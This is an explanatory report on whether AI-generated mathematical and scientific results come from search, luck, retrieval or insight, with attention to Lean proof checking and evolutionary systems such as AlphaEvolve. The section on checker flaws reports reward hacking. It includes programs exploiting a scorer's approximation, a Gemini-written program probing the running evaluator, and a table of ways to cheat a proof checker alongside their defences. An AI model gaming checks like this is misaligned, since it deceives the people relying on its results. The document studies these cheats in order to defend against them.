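# Telling search, luck and genuine insight apart in AI scientific results

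## The question and the terms needed to ask it

AI systems now produce new proofs, algorithms and mathematical constructions, as well as measurements and explanations in the natural sciences. In this report, a *result* is any such product that someone has reported, and its *origin* is how it came about. The four origins that matter most are search, luck, retrieval and insight. In search, a system generates many candidate answers and keeps those that pass a test. Luck is a success that the same system would seldom repeat on the same problem. Retrieval means reproducing an answer, or its decisive step, from training data or from documents found during the work. Insight is an understanding that explains why the result holds and helps with other problems. A correct result can have one or more of these origins, and its correctness does not reveal which.

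Take an invented example from the theory of error-correcting codes, which allow a receiver to repair garbled messages. Such a code is a collection of binary strings of one length, any two of which differ in at least some fixed number of places, and mathematicians want the collection to be as large as possible. Suppose the largest known collection for some length has 4,000 strings, and an AI system produces one with 4,100. A short program compares every pair of strings, about 8.4 million comparisons, and finds no two too close together. The record has fallen, and any of these histories could lie behind it:

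- The system wrote a million small programs, each of which printed a collection of strings. A test program scored them all, and one of the million beat the record.
- A team ran the system a thousand times. One run produced the collection, the other 999 produced nothing useful, and a second thousand might well produce nothing at all.
- A forgotten paper from the 1970s gives the same collection in an old notation, and the paper was among the system's training texts.
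- The system found a new principle, a symmetry that makes most of the pairwise conditions hold automatically, and built the collection around it. The same symmetry gives record collections at a dozen other lengths.

The team ends up with the same file of 4,100 lines in all four histories, so studying the file harder won't help much to tell them apart. If the collection has a symmetry, it has that symmetry in every history, whether or not the system used it.

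Hadari and Koberda (2026) pose a similar puzzle in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*. They consider two identical papers, one written by people without AI and the other entirely by an AI system. Any difference between the papers lies in how each relates to the activity that produced it. Hadari and Koberda are mainly concerned with human versus machine authorship, whereas the four histories of the code raise the puzzle about the machine's share of the work.

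### From problem to publication

Somebody first has to choose a problem and put it into a form that a system can work on. This fixes the search space, the set of candidates the system can propose. In the coding example, the team could ask for a bare list of strings or for a short program that prints the list, and a short program can only print a list with some regularity. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) describes this second approach as a search for mathematical objects that have concise descriptions as Python programs. Similarly, *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) recounts how the developers of DeepMind's AlphaTensor recast the search for faster ways of multiplying matrices as a game in a finite space of moves. Finding a good formulation can be a large part of solving the problem, and the insight in it may belong to the people who wrote it.

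The choice of problem also matters, because "solved an open problem" can describe work on an obscure question or a famous one. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician, runs a website that collects the questions Paul Erdős posed or popularised. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports that many of the Erdős problems AI systems solved were obscure and needed only straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Others, such as the unit distance conjecture, were famous and had remained unsolved despite many earlier papers.

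Next, a language model proposes candidates. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Given a prompt, it computes a probability for each possible token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. This is called sampling, and an operator can do it once or a million times. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can lead to a different proof or program each time. All four origins can enter at this step. A sample may reproduce a training text, follow a line of reasoning that would also work on other problems, or reach the answer through an improbable series of draws.

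Counting attempts is hard because many current systems run as agents, which execute code, read the output, abandon drafts and start over within a single attempt. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to the company's account in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each result took between 1 and 20 million tokens, so a single attempt could still include a great deal of trial and error.

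The candidates then pass through a filter, which is either a checker that accepts or rejects each one or a score that ranks them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a typical arrangement for a set of open problems. Epoch AI runs each model four times per problem, a program tests the answers, and a mathematician confirms any that pass before they count on the headline chart. Search needs this filter because a million unsorted samples would be useless. The filter also keeps lucky and retrieved candidates, because it tests only the answer.

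Finally, someone selects what to publish. In the coding example, a reader who hears about the one good run but not the other 999 will mistake luck for ability. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model, so the 372 in the release are roughly 9 percent of them. Leech and colleagues also note that only ten of the proofs came with their prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts. OpenAI did state how many problems it had tried, but according to Tao's *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), announcements frequently leave out facts such as the number of attempts, the computing spent, the amount of human help and the overlap with earlier literature.

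### What a checker establishes

The pair-comparing program in the coding example is about as simple as a checker gets, but mathematical arguments need a more elaborate one. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as a proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This involves so many steps that the checking is left to software called a proof assistant. Lean is the proof assistant most mathematicians use.

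Lean separates producing a proof from checking it. Any person or program may write the proof, by any method, and a small component called the kernel then checks it. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean* that the user needs to trust only the kernel. The kernel could itself contain a bug, so Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recommends exporting each proof and running several independently written checkers on it, because they are unlikely to share the same mistake.

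Until recently, people had to translate proofs into formal proofs by hand. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. Formal checking is now feasible for many AI results.

One weak point is the formal statement, because someone still has to check that it matches the theorem they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. If the Lean version says "natural numbers" instead, the statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false statement as well-formed,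 though no one could prove it. With a subtler mismatch, the wrong statement can have a valid proof, and Lean will accept that too. The same post estimates that, of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all.

When a result has passed every check, what do we still not know about it? On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper apart from a four-page note. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds: the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles, the code proves exactly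 that statement, and several independent checkers accept the proof. None of these grounds concerns how Alpöge and Claude found the proof. The checkers ran on an export of the finished proof, which contains no record of abandoned attempts or borrowed ideas.

A proof assistant's check does not depend on where a proof came from, so people can safely accept proofs from sources they have no reason to trust. For the same reason, a certificate of correctness is not evidence of the proof's origin.

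The prose around a proof is a weak guide to how the proof was found. A model can find an argument by trial and error and then write a fluent explanation of it, much as a textbook proves a theorem without showing the dead ends. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) compares AI and human research texts on the same problems, but says it does not try to recover the thinking behind them.

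### The gap between finding and checking

A computer can multiply two large primes in a fraction of a second. Recovering the primes from their product can take an enormous amount of computing, but anyone given the answer can confirm it with one multiplication. Adamczewski and Bloom call this a generator–verifier gap. The solution is a concrete object, such as a graph, a polynomial or an algorithm, that is hard to find but easy to check.

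Most open problems in mathematics don't have this form. Solving them requires proving a general statement, so there is no single object to test. Some benchmarks with program-based checkers also accept strong numerical evidence where a full proof is missing. And a program that tests objects can only confirm success. If no object of the required kind exists, it runs forever without showing this. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore require formal proofs. Their benchmark has 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, and a system must prove or disprove each one in Lean. But a system may find a correct argument and fail to formalise it, perhaps because Lean's library lacks a standard theorem the argument relies on.

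Results outside mathematics are usually harder to check. No program can certify a proposed disease mechanism in a second, for example. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems meant to do science on their own, concludes that generating candidates is the main difficulty where an easy and exact check exists. For most scientific hypotheses, the main difficulty is verification, and people still have to judge whether an idea is new and worth pursuing.

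How hard it is to check candidates affects which explanations of a result are plausible. An operator can test a million candidates only if each check takes very little time and money. Large-scale search is therefore a plausible explanation for a record-breaking code, but a poor one for a finding that needed a month of laboratory work per candidate. Retrieval doesn't require a checker, so it can occur in any field.

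### Why the origin still matters

The origin of a result matters for what we can learn from it about the system, and for what people can do next. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), an account of AI-guided proofs in the theory of Banach spaces, argues that a theorem's primary mathematical value, by contrast, should not depend on the path to it once someone has stated, proved and responsibly verified it. This seems right about the theorem, since a mathematician who wants to cite the new code can do so however it was found.

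The most practical issue is whether the system will succeed again. Adamczewski and Bloom reran a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on some of their conjectures. It disproved one, a question about colouring infinite graphs, in all six attempts. It proved two others in one attempt out of three. Lean accepted all of these proofs alike, and a press release about any of them would read the same, but they support different forecasts. The numbers are small and the attempts differed in budget and set-up, so one in three is a rough guide at best. (The pass@k measure, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, gives such forecasts a precise form.)

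Counting failures also raises the cost per result. The successful proof of one of those conjectures cost $363 in computing. Across all attempts, including 172 on 56 conjectures that the model never resolved, Adamczewski and Bloom spent over $220,000 to settle five. That is about $44,000 per settled conjecture, which is the figure someone planning a research budget needs.

Another question is whether anyone learns why the result holds. For centuries mathematicians used proof as a proxy for understanding, but *AI and humanity's long conversation* argues that this proxy has been growing less reliable for about fifty years. The Riemann proof is an extreme case. Hadari and Koberda observe that when it was certified, mathematicians could give public grounds for accepting the theorem, but still faced the separate task of explaining why the argument works and where else its ideas might lead. OpenAI's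 *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* similarly describes the company's manuscripts as a form of raw research data that experts must help turn into understanding. Tao goes further and would treat a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even after formal verification.

How a result was found doesn't settle this last question by itself. People can learn from a result that a machine reached by blind search, and an insight inside a model may never reach a reader. When GPT-6 Astra disproved a 1931 Erdős conjecture about sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums, its argument used sequences of matrices. Bloom, trying to understand the argument, recast it in terms of lattices, which he found more natural. Some of the current understanding of the result therefore came from a person, after the proof was found.

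Most real results will have mixed origins. The new code might come from a team that thought to ask for programs, a model that recalled a technique from a 1970s paper, and ten thousand samples, one of which combined the technique with a symmetry nobody had tried. Retrieval is also a matter of degree. Adamczewski and Bloom, following Tao, describe a spectrum that runs from reproducing a published solution to recombining known techniques in ways that count as legitimate research, and they warn that experts may need considerable time to place a given proof on it. So the useful question is usually how much of the success depended on each ingredient. One way to find out is to rerun the system with one ingredient changed, using fewer samples, a plainer formulation, a model not trained on the old paper, or a related problem.

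## What search is and how much it explains

Every search has a search space, a checker or score that determines which candidates to keep, and a *proposer*, the procedure that picks the next candidate to try. Proposers differ in how much information they use.

*Blind enumeration* goes through the candidates in a fixed order and ignores both what they mean and how well earlier ones did. Odrzywołek (2026), in *Diversity of EML-type operators*, describes a benchmark of this kind, which substitutes every one of the 2³² (about 4.3 billion) numbers in a common computer format into the equation eˣ = x². Around 2004 this took 15 minutes on an ordinary processor, and a current graphics card does it in 10 milliseconds. Direct searches can also settle real questions, as when Lander and Parkin refuted a conjecture of Euler's by finding that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

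*Random sampling from a trained model* uses whatever the model learned in training. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, describe the simplest version, which is to prompt a language model many times to write a program for the task, run all the programs and take the best. The model writes each program independently, without using the results of earlier attempts.

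*Evolutionary search* adds feedback. The system puts good earlier candidates into the prompt, and the model proposes changes to them. (Gideoni and colleagues also test a halfway version, in which the prompt contains earlier programs that ran without errors, picked at random rather than by score.)

### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a well-documented example of evolutionary search. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that the user first supplies two things: an evaluation program that gives any candidate a score, and a starting program with markers around the parts that the system may change. The starting program can be as crude as a function that returns a constant. The system then repeats this loop:

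1. It draws a parent program from a database of earlier programs, plus a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores, and any instructions, equations or papers that the user has provided.
3. A language model replies with a proposed change, written as passages of code to find and the code to put in their place.
4. The system applies the change, runs the new program and scores it. To save computing, it can start with easy tests and drop a program that fails them.
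5. The new program goes into the database with its score.

Selection happens when the system chooses parents, and it favours programs with high scores. The system keeps a range of programs rather than only the best one, because small changes to one program soon stop helping. Its database draws on two older techniques, one that keeps the best program of each of many types and one that lets separate populations evolve side by side.

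One AlphaEvolve run started from a standard numerical method for finding faster ways to multiply matrices. After 15 changes, the program included random noise to aid exploration and a penalty that pulled the numbers in the solution towards whole and half numbers. AlphaEvolve's programs found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. The credit for this is mixed, because the prompt had asked for solutions close to whole numbers. Feeding evolved programs back to the model did help, though. When Novikov and colleagues gave it the same starting program every time instead, results got worse on both problems they tested.

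Counting the candidates such a system has tried is hard. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems, mostly in what they call search mode. In this mode, each program in the database is itself a search procedure, with a time limit of, say, 100 seconds to find the best object it can. One call to the language model can therefore start a low-compute search through millions of objects. Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026), in *ImprovEvolve*, explicitly separate these two levels of search. In their work on packing 11 hexagons into a larger one, each evolved program refines 10 starting arrangements and then tries 165 perturbations of the best one. A run that tested 1,000 programs would have tested at least 175,000 arrangements, and either number could be reported as the number of candidates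 tried.

### Measuring the proposer's contribution in bits

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes a measure that helps divide credit for a success between the proposer and the number of attempts. To calculate it, we rank the possible outcomes from worst to best and give each the probability that it would arise without optimisation. If P is the total probability of all outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, the optimisation power is log₂(1/P) bits. For example, if one random try in a million would do as well, the optimisation power is about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

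The same arithmetic can split the credit for a search. When each draw succeeds with probability P, a success takes 1/P draws on average. Suppose blind search needs about 2⁴⁰ candidates (a trillion) and the system needs 2¹⁰ (a thousand). Then:

proposer's contribution = log₂(2⁴⁰ / 2¹⁰) = 40 − 10 = 30 bits

Each bit halves the number of candidates left to test. Of the 40 bits, 10 came from testing a thousand candidates and keeping the one that worked, and the proposer is credited with the other 30. A proposer that got the answer on its first try would be credited with all 40, and blind enumeration with none. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected that his measure ignores the number of trials, but dividing by the number of candidates the system tested accounts for them.

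Published figures allow rough estimates. On one problem in analysis, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap language model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, so the expensive model was worth about one extra bit. The cheap model still cost less overall, because the expensive one cost 15 to 30 times as much per token. On a harder problem, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions. Novikov and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, while its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions. That ratio of about a thousand would be worth 10 bits, but it overstates AlphaEvolve's advantage because its samples are longer programs that can each run for hours.

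All these figures depend on the baseline. Suppose the system found the hypothetical record-breaking code with 4,100 strings after 2¹⁰ samples. If random lists of strings would have needed 2⁴⁰⁰ attempts, the proposer contributed 390 bits. If random short programs would have needed 2⁴⁰, it contributed 30. If an older language model would have needed 2¹³, the new one contributed 3. All three answers are valid, but the credit is divided differently in each. The 360 bits between random lists and random programs belong to whoever decided to search among programs. Gideoni and colleagues compared AI systems on mathematical problems and found that decisions like that can matter more than the search machinery.

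One commenter, Toby, gave Yudkowsky an example where the measure gives an odd result. Writing 10 million identical binary digits is worth 9,999,999 bits, because only two strings qualify, all 0s and all 1s. Writing 10 million binary digits that play as a pleasant song is worth fewer bits, because far more strings qualify. Yet a few lines of code solve the first task, and the second is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that a string of identical digits really would be harder to find for someone who drew strings at random and could only check whether each one passed. It looks easy to us because we think in terms of short programs, and the right program comes early in any list of them. If the baseline is random programs instead of random strings, a string of identical digits is worth far fewer bits.

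The measure also doesn't distinguish knowing a principle from knowing an answer. Another commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to a huge abandoned bank account and so gains more optimisation power than Einstein. Likewise, a model that has memorised a solution finds it on the first try and scores all 40 bits. So a high number of bits rules out blind search, but the result could still come from either retrieval or insight.

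Some of the proposer's bits may come from the prompt. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small sets of points in a plane of q² points, subject to a condition on lines. Without hints, it found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. They then added one fact to the prompt, that a set could leave out about q^1.5 points, which is a much better result when q is large. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and later matched it. The hint changed where the system searched, even though it didn't say how to build such a set.

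### The argument that all discovery is search

If a proposer contributes 30 bits, where did it get them? Perhaps from earlier searches. Odrzywołek argues for a strong version of this view, after making a surprising discovery by exhaustive enumeration. His EML operator, eml(x, y) = eˣ − ln y, can reproduce every function on a scientific calculator if one combines it with itself and the number 1. Genuinely new knowledge, he concludes, comes from what is "always brute-force search in disguise". His case is brief and informal, but it has roughly these steps:

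1. When people solve a problem without trying every possibility, they use a method.
2. Somebody had to discover the method, and one can enumerate candidate methods just as one enumerates candidate answers.
3. People can reuse a method once they have it, including to speed up later searches.
4. The justification for a discovery usually comes afterwards, so a tidy explanation is no evidence that reasoning led to it.
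5. New knowledge therefore always comes from brute-force search, either directly or through methods that earlier brute-force search produced.

The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued in 1960 that all real gains in knowledge rest on blind variation and selective retention, as in biological evolution. Vision and reasoning let us skip much of the trial and error, but on his account they contain knowledge that earlier blind variation and selection produced. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, also treated problem solving as search. They emphasized *heuristics*, rules of thumb that pick out promising candidates, because without them the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially.

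Critics can reply that a good heuristic is itself knowledge. Campbell agreed that this was true of his shortcuts, so part of the dispute is only about how the knowledge was first acquired. Even if all of the proposer's 30 bits originally came from blind search, the system has them now. If they also help with the next problem, the system has something that blind enumeration lacks.

Step 2 is also weaker than it looks, because methods that could in principle be found by enumeration may not have been found that way. A machine that had tested 10¹⁸ candidates a second since the Big Bang would have tested about 2¹¹⁸, enough to cover every possible file of up to 14 bytes but not every 15-byte file. Many different programs can do the same job, and a search needs to find only one of them, but most useful methods take far more than 15 bytes to write down.

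A defender could answer that real searches proceed in stages and keep partial successes. Suppose a program needs 15 improvements, and one in 128 proposals supplies the next improvement. Finding all 15 at once would take about 2¹⁰⁵ attempts, while finding them one at a time would take about 1,900. The later proposals, however, aren't blind, since they build on what earlier stages kept. The search also needs a score that rewards partial progress, which people often have to design. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues could have counted the touching cylinders in each arrangement, but a score based on the distances between cylinders made the search faster and more successful. A proof checker that only accepts or rejects finished proofs doesn't measure partial progress.

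Odrzywołek's experience shows both what search can find and where it falls short. The EML operator is a good example of discovery with almost no help from the proposer, although a person chose which formulas to enumerate and how to test them. Another researcher later found a general scheme that covers all the known operators of this type, but exhaustive or fine-tuned search is still the only workable way to find new ones. But Odrzywołek says that a decade of such searches before EML only rediscovered known results. He also gives a formula for recovering eˣ from a related function, which he describes as far beyond the reach of direct enumeration. He suggests that brute force could have refuted several famous conjectures years before AI systems did in 2026, but he doesn't estimate how many candidates that would have taken, and it is easy to pick a small search space once the answer is known.

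Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is a harder case. It was so unconventional that some experts suspected the operator had made a mistake. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, describing its training as millions of small discoveries stacked on one another. That sounds like search, but by the time of the match the results were stored in the program and guided its choice of moves. The proposer therefore contributed a great deal if we count candidates only from the match, but much less if we include all the training games. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard human corner patterns during 40 days of training, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Human players now study AlphaGo Zero's patterns and use them in their games, so the search evidently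 produced knowledge.

The hexagon packings give a cleaner comparison. Kravatskiy and colleagues evolved a program for 11 hexagons, and with more computing but no further evolution it also set records for 12, 15 and 16. A second program, which they evolved by a more conventional method under the same limits, produced overlapping hexagons for larger numbers. Both programs came from evolutionary search, but only the first was much use beyond the problem it was evolved for. If search means any process that tries things and keeps what works, then all discovery may be search, but a definition that broad doesn't distinguish a search that produced a method from one that produced only an answer.

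### Why search finds flaws in the checker

A search keeps any candidate that passes the checker, whether or not it is what the user wanted. Suppose one candidate in 2⁴⁰ is a real answer and one in 2²⁰ is a false answer that the checker accepts. False answers then outnumber real ones by about a million to one, so blind search will almost certainly find a false one first. Harder problems make this worse because real answers get rarer while false ones stay just as common. A better proposer helps only if it raises the ratio of real answers to false ones, and a model that writes good code may be good at finding both.

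Georgiev and colleagues ran into this on the first problem they tried, which was to find a function that makes a certain integral large. Their scoring program approximated the integral numerically, and AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing wildly irregular functions that exploited the approximation to get impossibly high scores. They say they would now allow only functions made of flat steps of fixed width, which had worked on similar problems. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer it towards valid solutions.

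More capable models can attack the checker itself. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports a cloud-scheduling task on which genuine programs scored about 0.01 at best, while cheating ones typically scored above 0.015. One cheating program, written by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, searched the functions running at that moment for those that did the evaluation, and tried to use them to test its options in advance. The researchers found such cases by reading the code, then discarded every program that scored above 0.015. This crude filter would also discard a real breakthrough, and it misses any cheating program with a modest score.

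*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that in evolutionary search, a single false solution with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread its flaw through the population. The paper's system, Vesper, has a second AI agent read the code of every candidate that passes, and bars suspected cheats from becoming parents. This should catch blatant cheats, but the second agent can also make mistakes, and a long enough search will tend to favour the cheats it misses.

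Dharna and colleagues collected 26 firsthand accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, some by making real discoveries, such as Move 37, and others by exploiting loopholes. They conclude that the same optimisation process produces both. If so, weakening the search would reduce discoveries as well as cheating, so it makes more sense to strengthen the checker.

### Hardened proof checking

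FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark of open conjectures that systems must settle in Lean, assumes that a system may try to cheat. Adamczewski and Bloom accept a proof only if it passes Comparator, a checking program from the organisation that develops Lean. The AI system works in one isolated environment and Comparator runs in another, and neither has network access. The main defences are as follows:

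| Way to cheat | Defence |
|---|---|
| Alter the local copy of Lean, its library or the problem file | Only the text of the proof leaves the system's environment, and Comparator uses clean copies of everything else |
| Hide code in the proof that runs during compilation and changes the verdict | Comparator compiles the proof in a restricted sandbox and reaches its verdict outside it |
| Prove a different theorem, or redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial | The statement, and every definition it depends on, must be identical to a trusted copy |
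| Assume the result as an axiom, or leave a gap with Lean's placeholder for missing proofs | Comparator allows only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Switch off or bypass the kernel's check | Comparator runs the whole proof through the kernel again from scratch |

Checkers written by hand for a single problem are much easier to fool. Adamczewski and Bloom give the example of HorizonMath, another benchmark of unsolved problems, which accepts a formula if its value matches a reference number to high precision. A system could pass by writing out the digits, so HorizonMath needs a language model to reject such answers. Checkers can also fail to recognise correct solutions. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems from a different benchmark because their checkers might have missed correct solutions.

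If Comparator's defences hold, a system can make as many attempts as its budget allows without raising the chance of a false pass. People still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox, and trust that each formal statement matches the meaning of the original problem. An automated pipeline wrote 18 of the benchmark's 68 statements, and Bloom read each of those himself to confirm the match.

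## Comparing systems with simple baselines at equal cost

Researchers can find out how much an elaborate search system contributes to a result by running a much simpler system on the same problem at the same cost. If the simple system does as well, the added complexity contributed little.

The history of neural architecture search, which automates the design of neural networks, shows why comparisons with simple baselines are useful. Early systems used complicated methods to choose which designs to try. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar showed that random search, with early stopping of unpromising designs, did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method, on two standard benchmarks. Random search plausibly did well because people had already filled the search space with good designs.

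The other episode followed DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which in October 2022 cut the number of multiplications needed to multiply two 5 × 5 matrices, in arithmetic modulo 2, from 98 to 96. Within days Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer found a scheme with 95. Their approach, which they developed into the *flip graph* method, walks at random from one correct scheme to another and uses no neural network. However, they reached 95 by modifying AlphaTensor's scheme, and nobody compared the two methods using equal amounts of computing. So we can't tell whether random walks alone would have reached 95 with as much computing as AlphaTensor used.

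### What has to be equal

A *compute-matched baseline* is a simpler method that gets the same budget, language model, search space and knowledge in the prompt as the system under test. The checker and tuning effort should match too, because a difference in any of these conditions can make the wrong method look better.

A system's result can depend on its prompt. In the circle-packing problem, a program must place 26 circles in a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, comes with a prompt for this problem that includes the best known total and hints, such as putting larger circles near the centre. Gideoni and colleagues found that ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plain description of the task.

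Giving every method the expert prompt wouldn't have been fair either, because both simple baselines did worse with it than with the plain prompt. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the expert prompt's hints to correct mistakes they had seen ShinkaEvolve make, which other methods may not share. Gideoni's team therefore used minimal prompts for every method.

Checkers can mislead in a similar way. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compares evolutionary systems with independent sampling on the task of scheduling 300 database transactions. The best evolved program scored about five times as high as the best independent sample, but it had scheduled only three of the transactions. When programs from both methods had to schedule all 300, the lead fell to 2 percent. Time limits matter too. *Hill Sampling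 for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) reports a particularly large improvement from letting each program run for 20 seconds instead of 5.

Gideoni and colleagues tuned ShinkaEvolve before their main comparison because it couldn't compete with their baselines at its default settings. Researchers who tune only their own method and run the rival at its defaults can easily get a meaningless win.

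### Which budget to match

We can match a system and its baseline on money, the number of candidates evaluated or elapsed time. The right choice depends on what is scarce. If each candidate needs an expensive laboratory test, we should match the number of evaluations. If a fast program checks the candidates, most of the cost comes from running the language model, so matching money or tokens makes more sense.

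These budgets can lead to different conclusions because one system may use far more tokens per candidate than another. Oved and colleagues examined the logs of 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks. Each evolved program took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, because the prompts include earlier programs, which grow longer during the run. A program sampled from the task description alone took 4,000 to 6,000. A comparison at equal numbers of programs therefore gives evolution about six times as many tokens.

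In one comparison, OpenEvolve, an open reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, beat independent sampling by 2 percent on a data-broadcasting task when both generated the same number of programs. It lost by 1 percent when both used the same number of tokens, though the margin of error for that result includes a tie. The cost per program also varies between systems. In Gideoni and colleagues' experiments, ShinkaEvolve's programs were slightly cheaper than the baselines', perhaps because ShinkaEvolve sometimes used cheaper models.

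Comparing systems by elapsed time favours methods that can run in parallel. Independent samples don't have to wait for one another, so the baselines took 1 to 3 hours per mathematical problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about 10. AlphaEvolve can also finish sooner at a higher cost. On one problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that it beat the previous record much sooner with 20 parallel threads than with 2, but made more model calls in total.

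The unit used to measure computation also matters when comparing language models. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) ran evolutionary search with several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. The larger models scored higher at equal numbers of calls. But each call to a larger model takes more arithmetic, and when the paper plotted scores against the amount of arithmetic, the curves for three of the sizes nearly coincided on one problem.

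Even when methods are compared in the same unit, the winner can change with the size of the budget. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, compared the same three evolutionary methods on the broadcasting task. One of them, EvoX, came last when each method had a single run, but first when each could keep the best of 40 runs.

### Nine mathematical bounds at $20 each

Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with the two simpler methods described earlier, independent sampling and sequential sampling, on nine problems from the original AlphaEvolve paper. The goal in each problem is to find a list of numbers, such as the coordinates of some points, that maximizes or minimizes a quantity. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. Sequential sampling generates 20 programs per round and puts three random ones that ran, with their scores, into the prompt for the next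 round. After ten rounds, it starts again from nothing.

All the methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models, whose training data ended several months before the AlphaEvolve paper came out, so the models couldn't have memorised AlphaEvolve's answers. These are the best results each method found:

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
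| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
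| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems and AlphaEvolve on four. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four and AlphaEvolve on two. By average rank, sequential sampling (1.8) and ShinkaEvolve (1.9) performed about equally, and independent sampling (2.3) was somewhat behind.

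This is good evidence that ShinkaEvolve's machinery added little at this budget, but the exact counts are uncertain. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so a lucky or unlucky run could change them. *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, an earlier workshop paper by Gideoni, Tang and colleagues, reported that independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the nine problems. In the later comparison, it did so on four.

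The AlphaEvolve column isn't matched for cost, because AlphaEvolve's budget for these problems is unknown. Google DeepMind hasn't released the system, so *TurboEvolve* (2026), which reran several open systems at matched cost, also had to use AlphaEvolve's published figures. Gideoni and colleagues think the budget was probably much more than $20, and that AlphaEvolve also had more expert knowledge in its prompts. A tie with AlphaEvolve is therefore impressive for a $20 baseline, but we can't tell whether a loss is due to the baseline's method or to differences in budget and prompts.

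The baselines' worst loss was on the kissing number, which is the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record, while both baselines reached only 438. Gideoni and colleagues introduced sequential sampling partly for problems like this, where improving an arrangement step by step should help, but it did no better than independent sampling.

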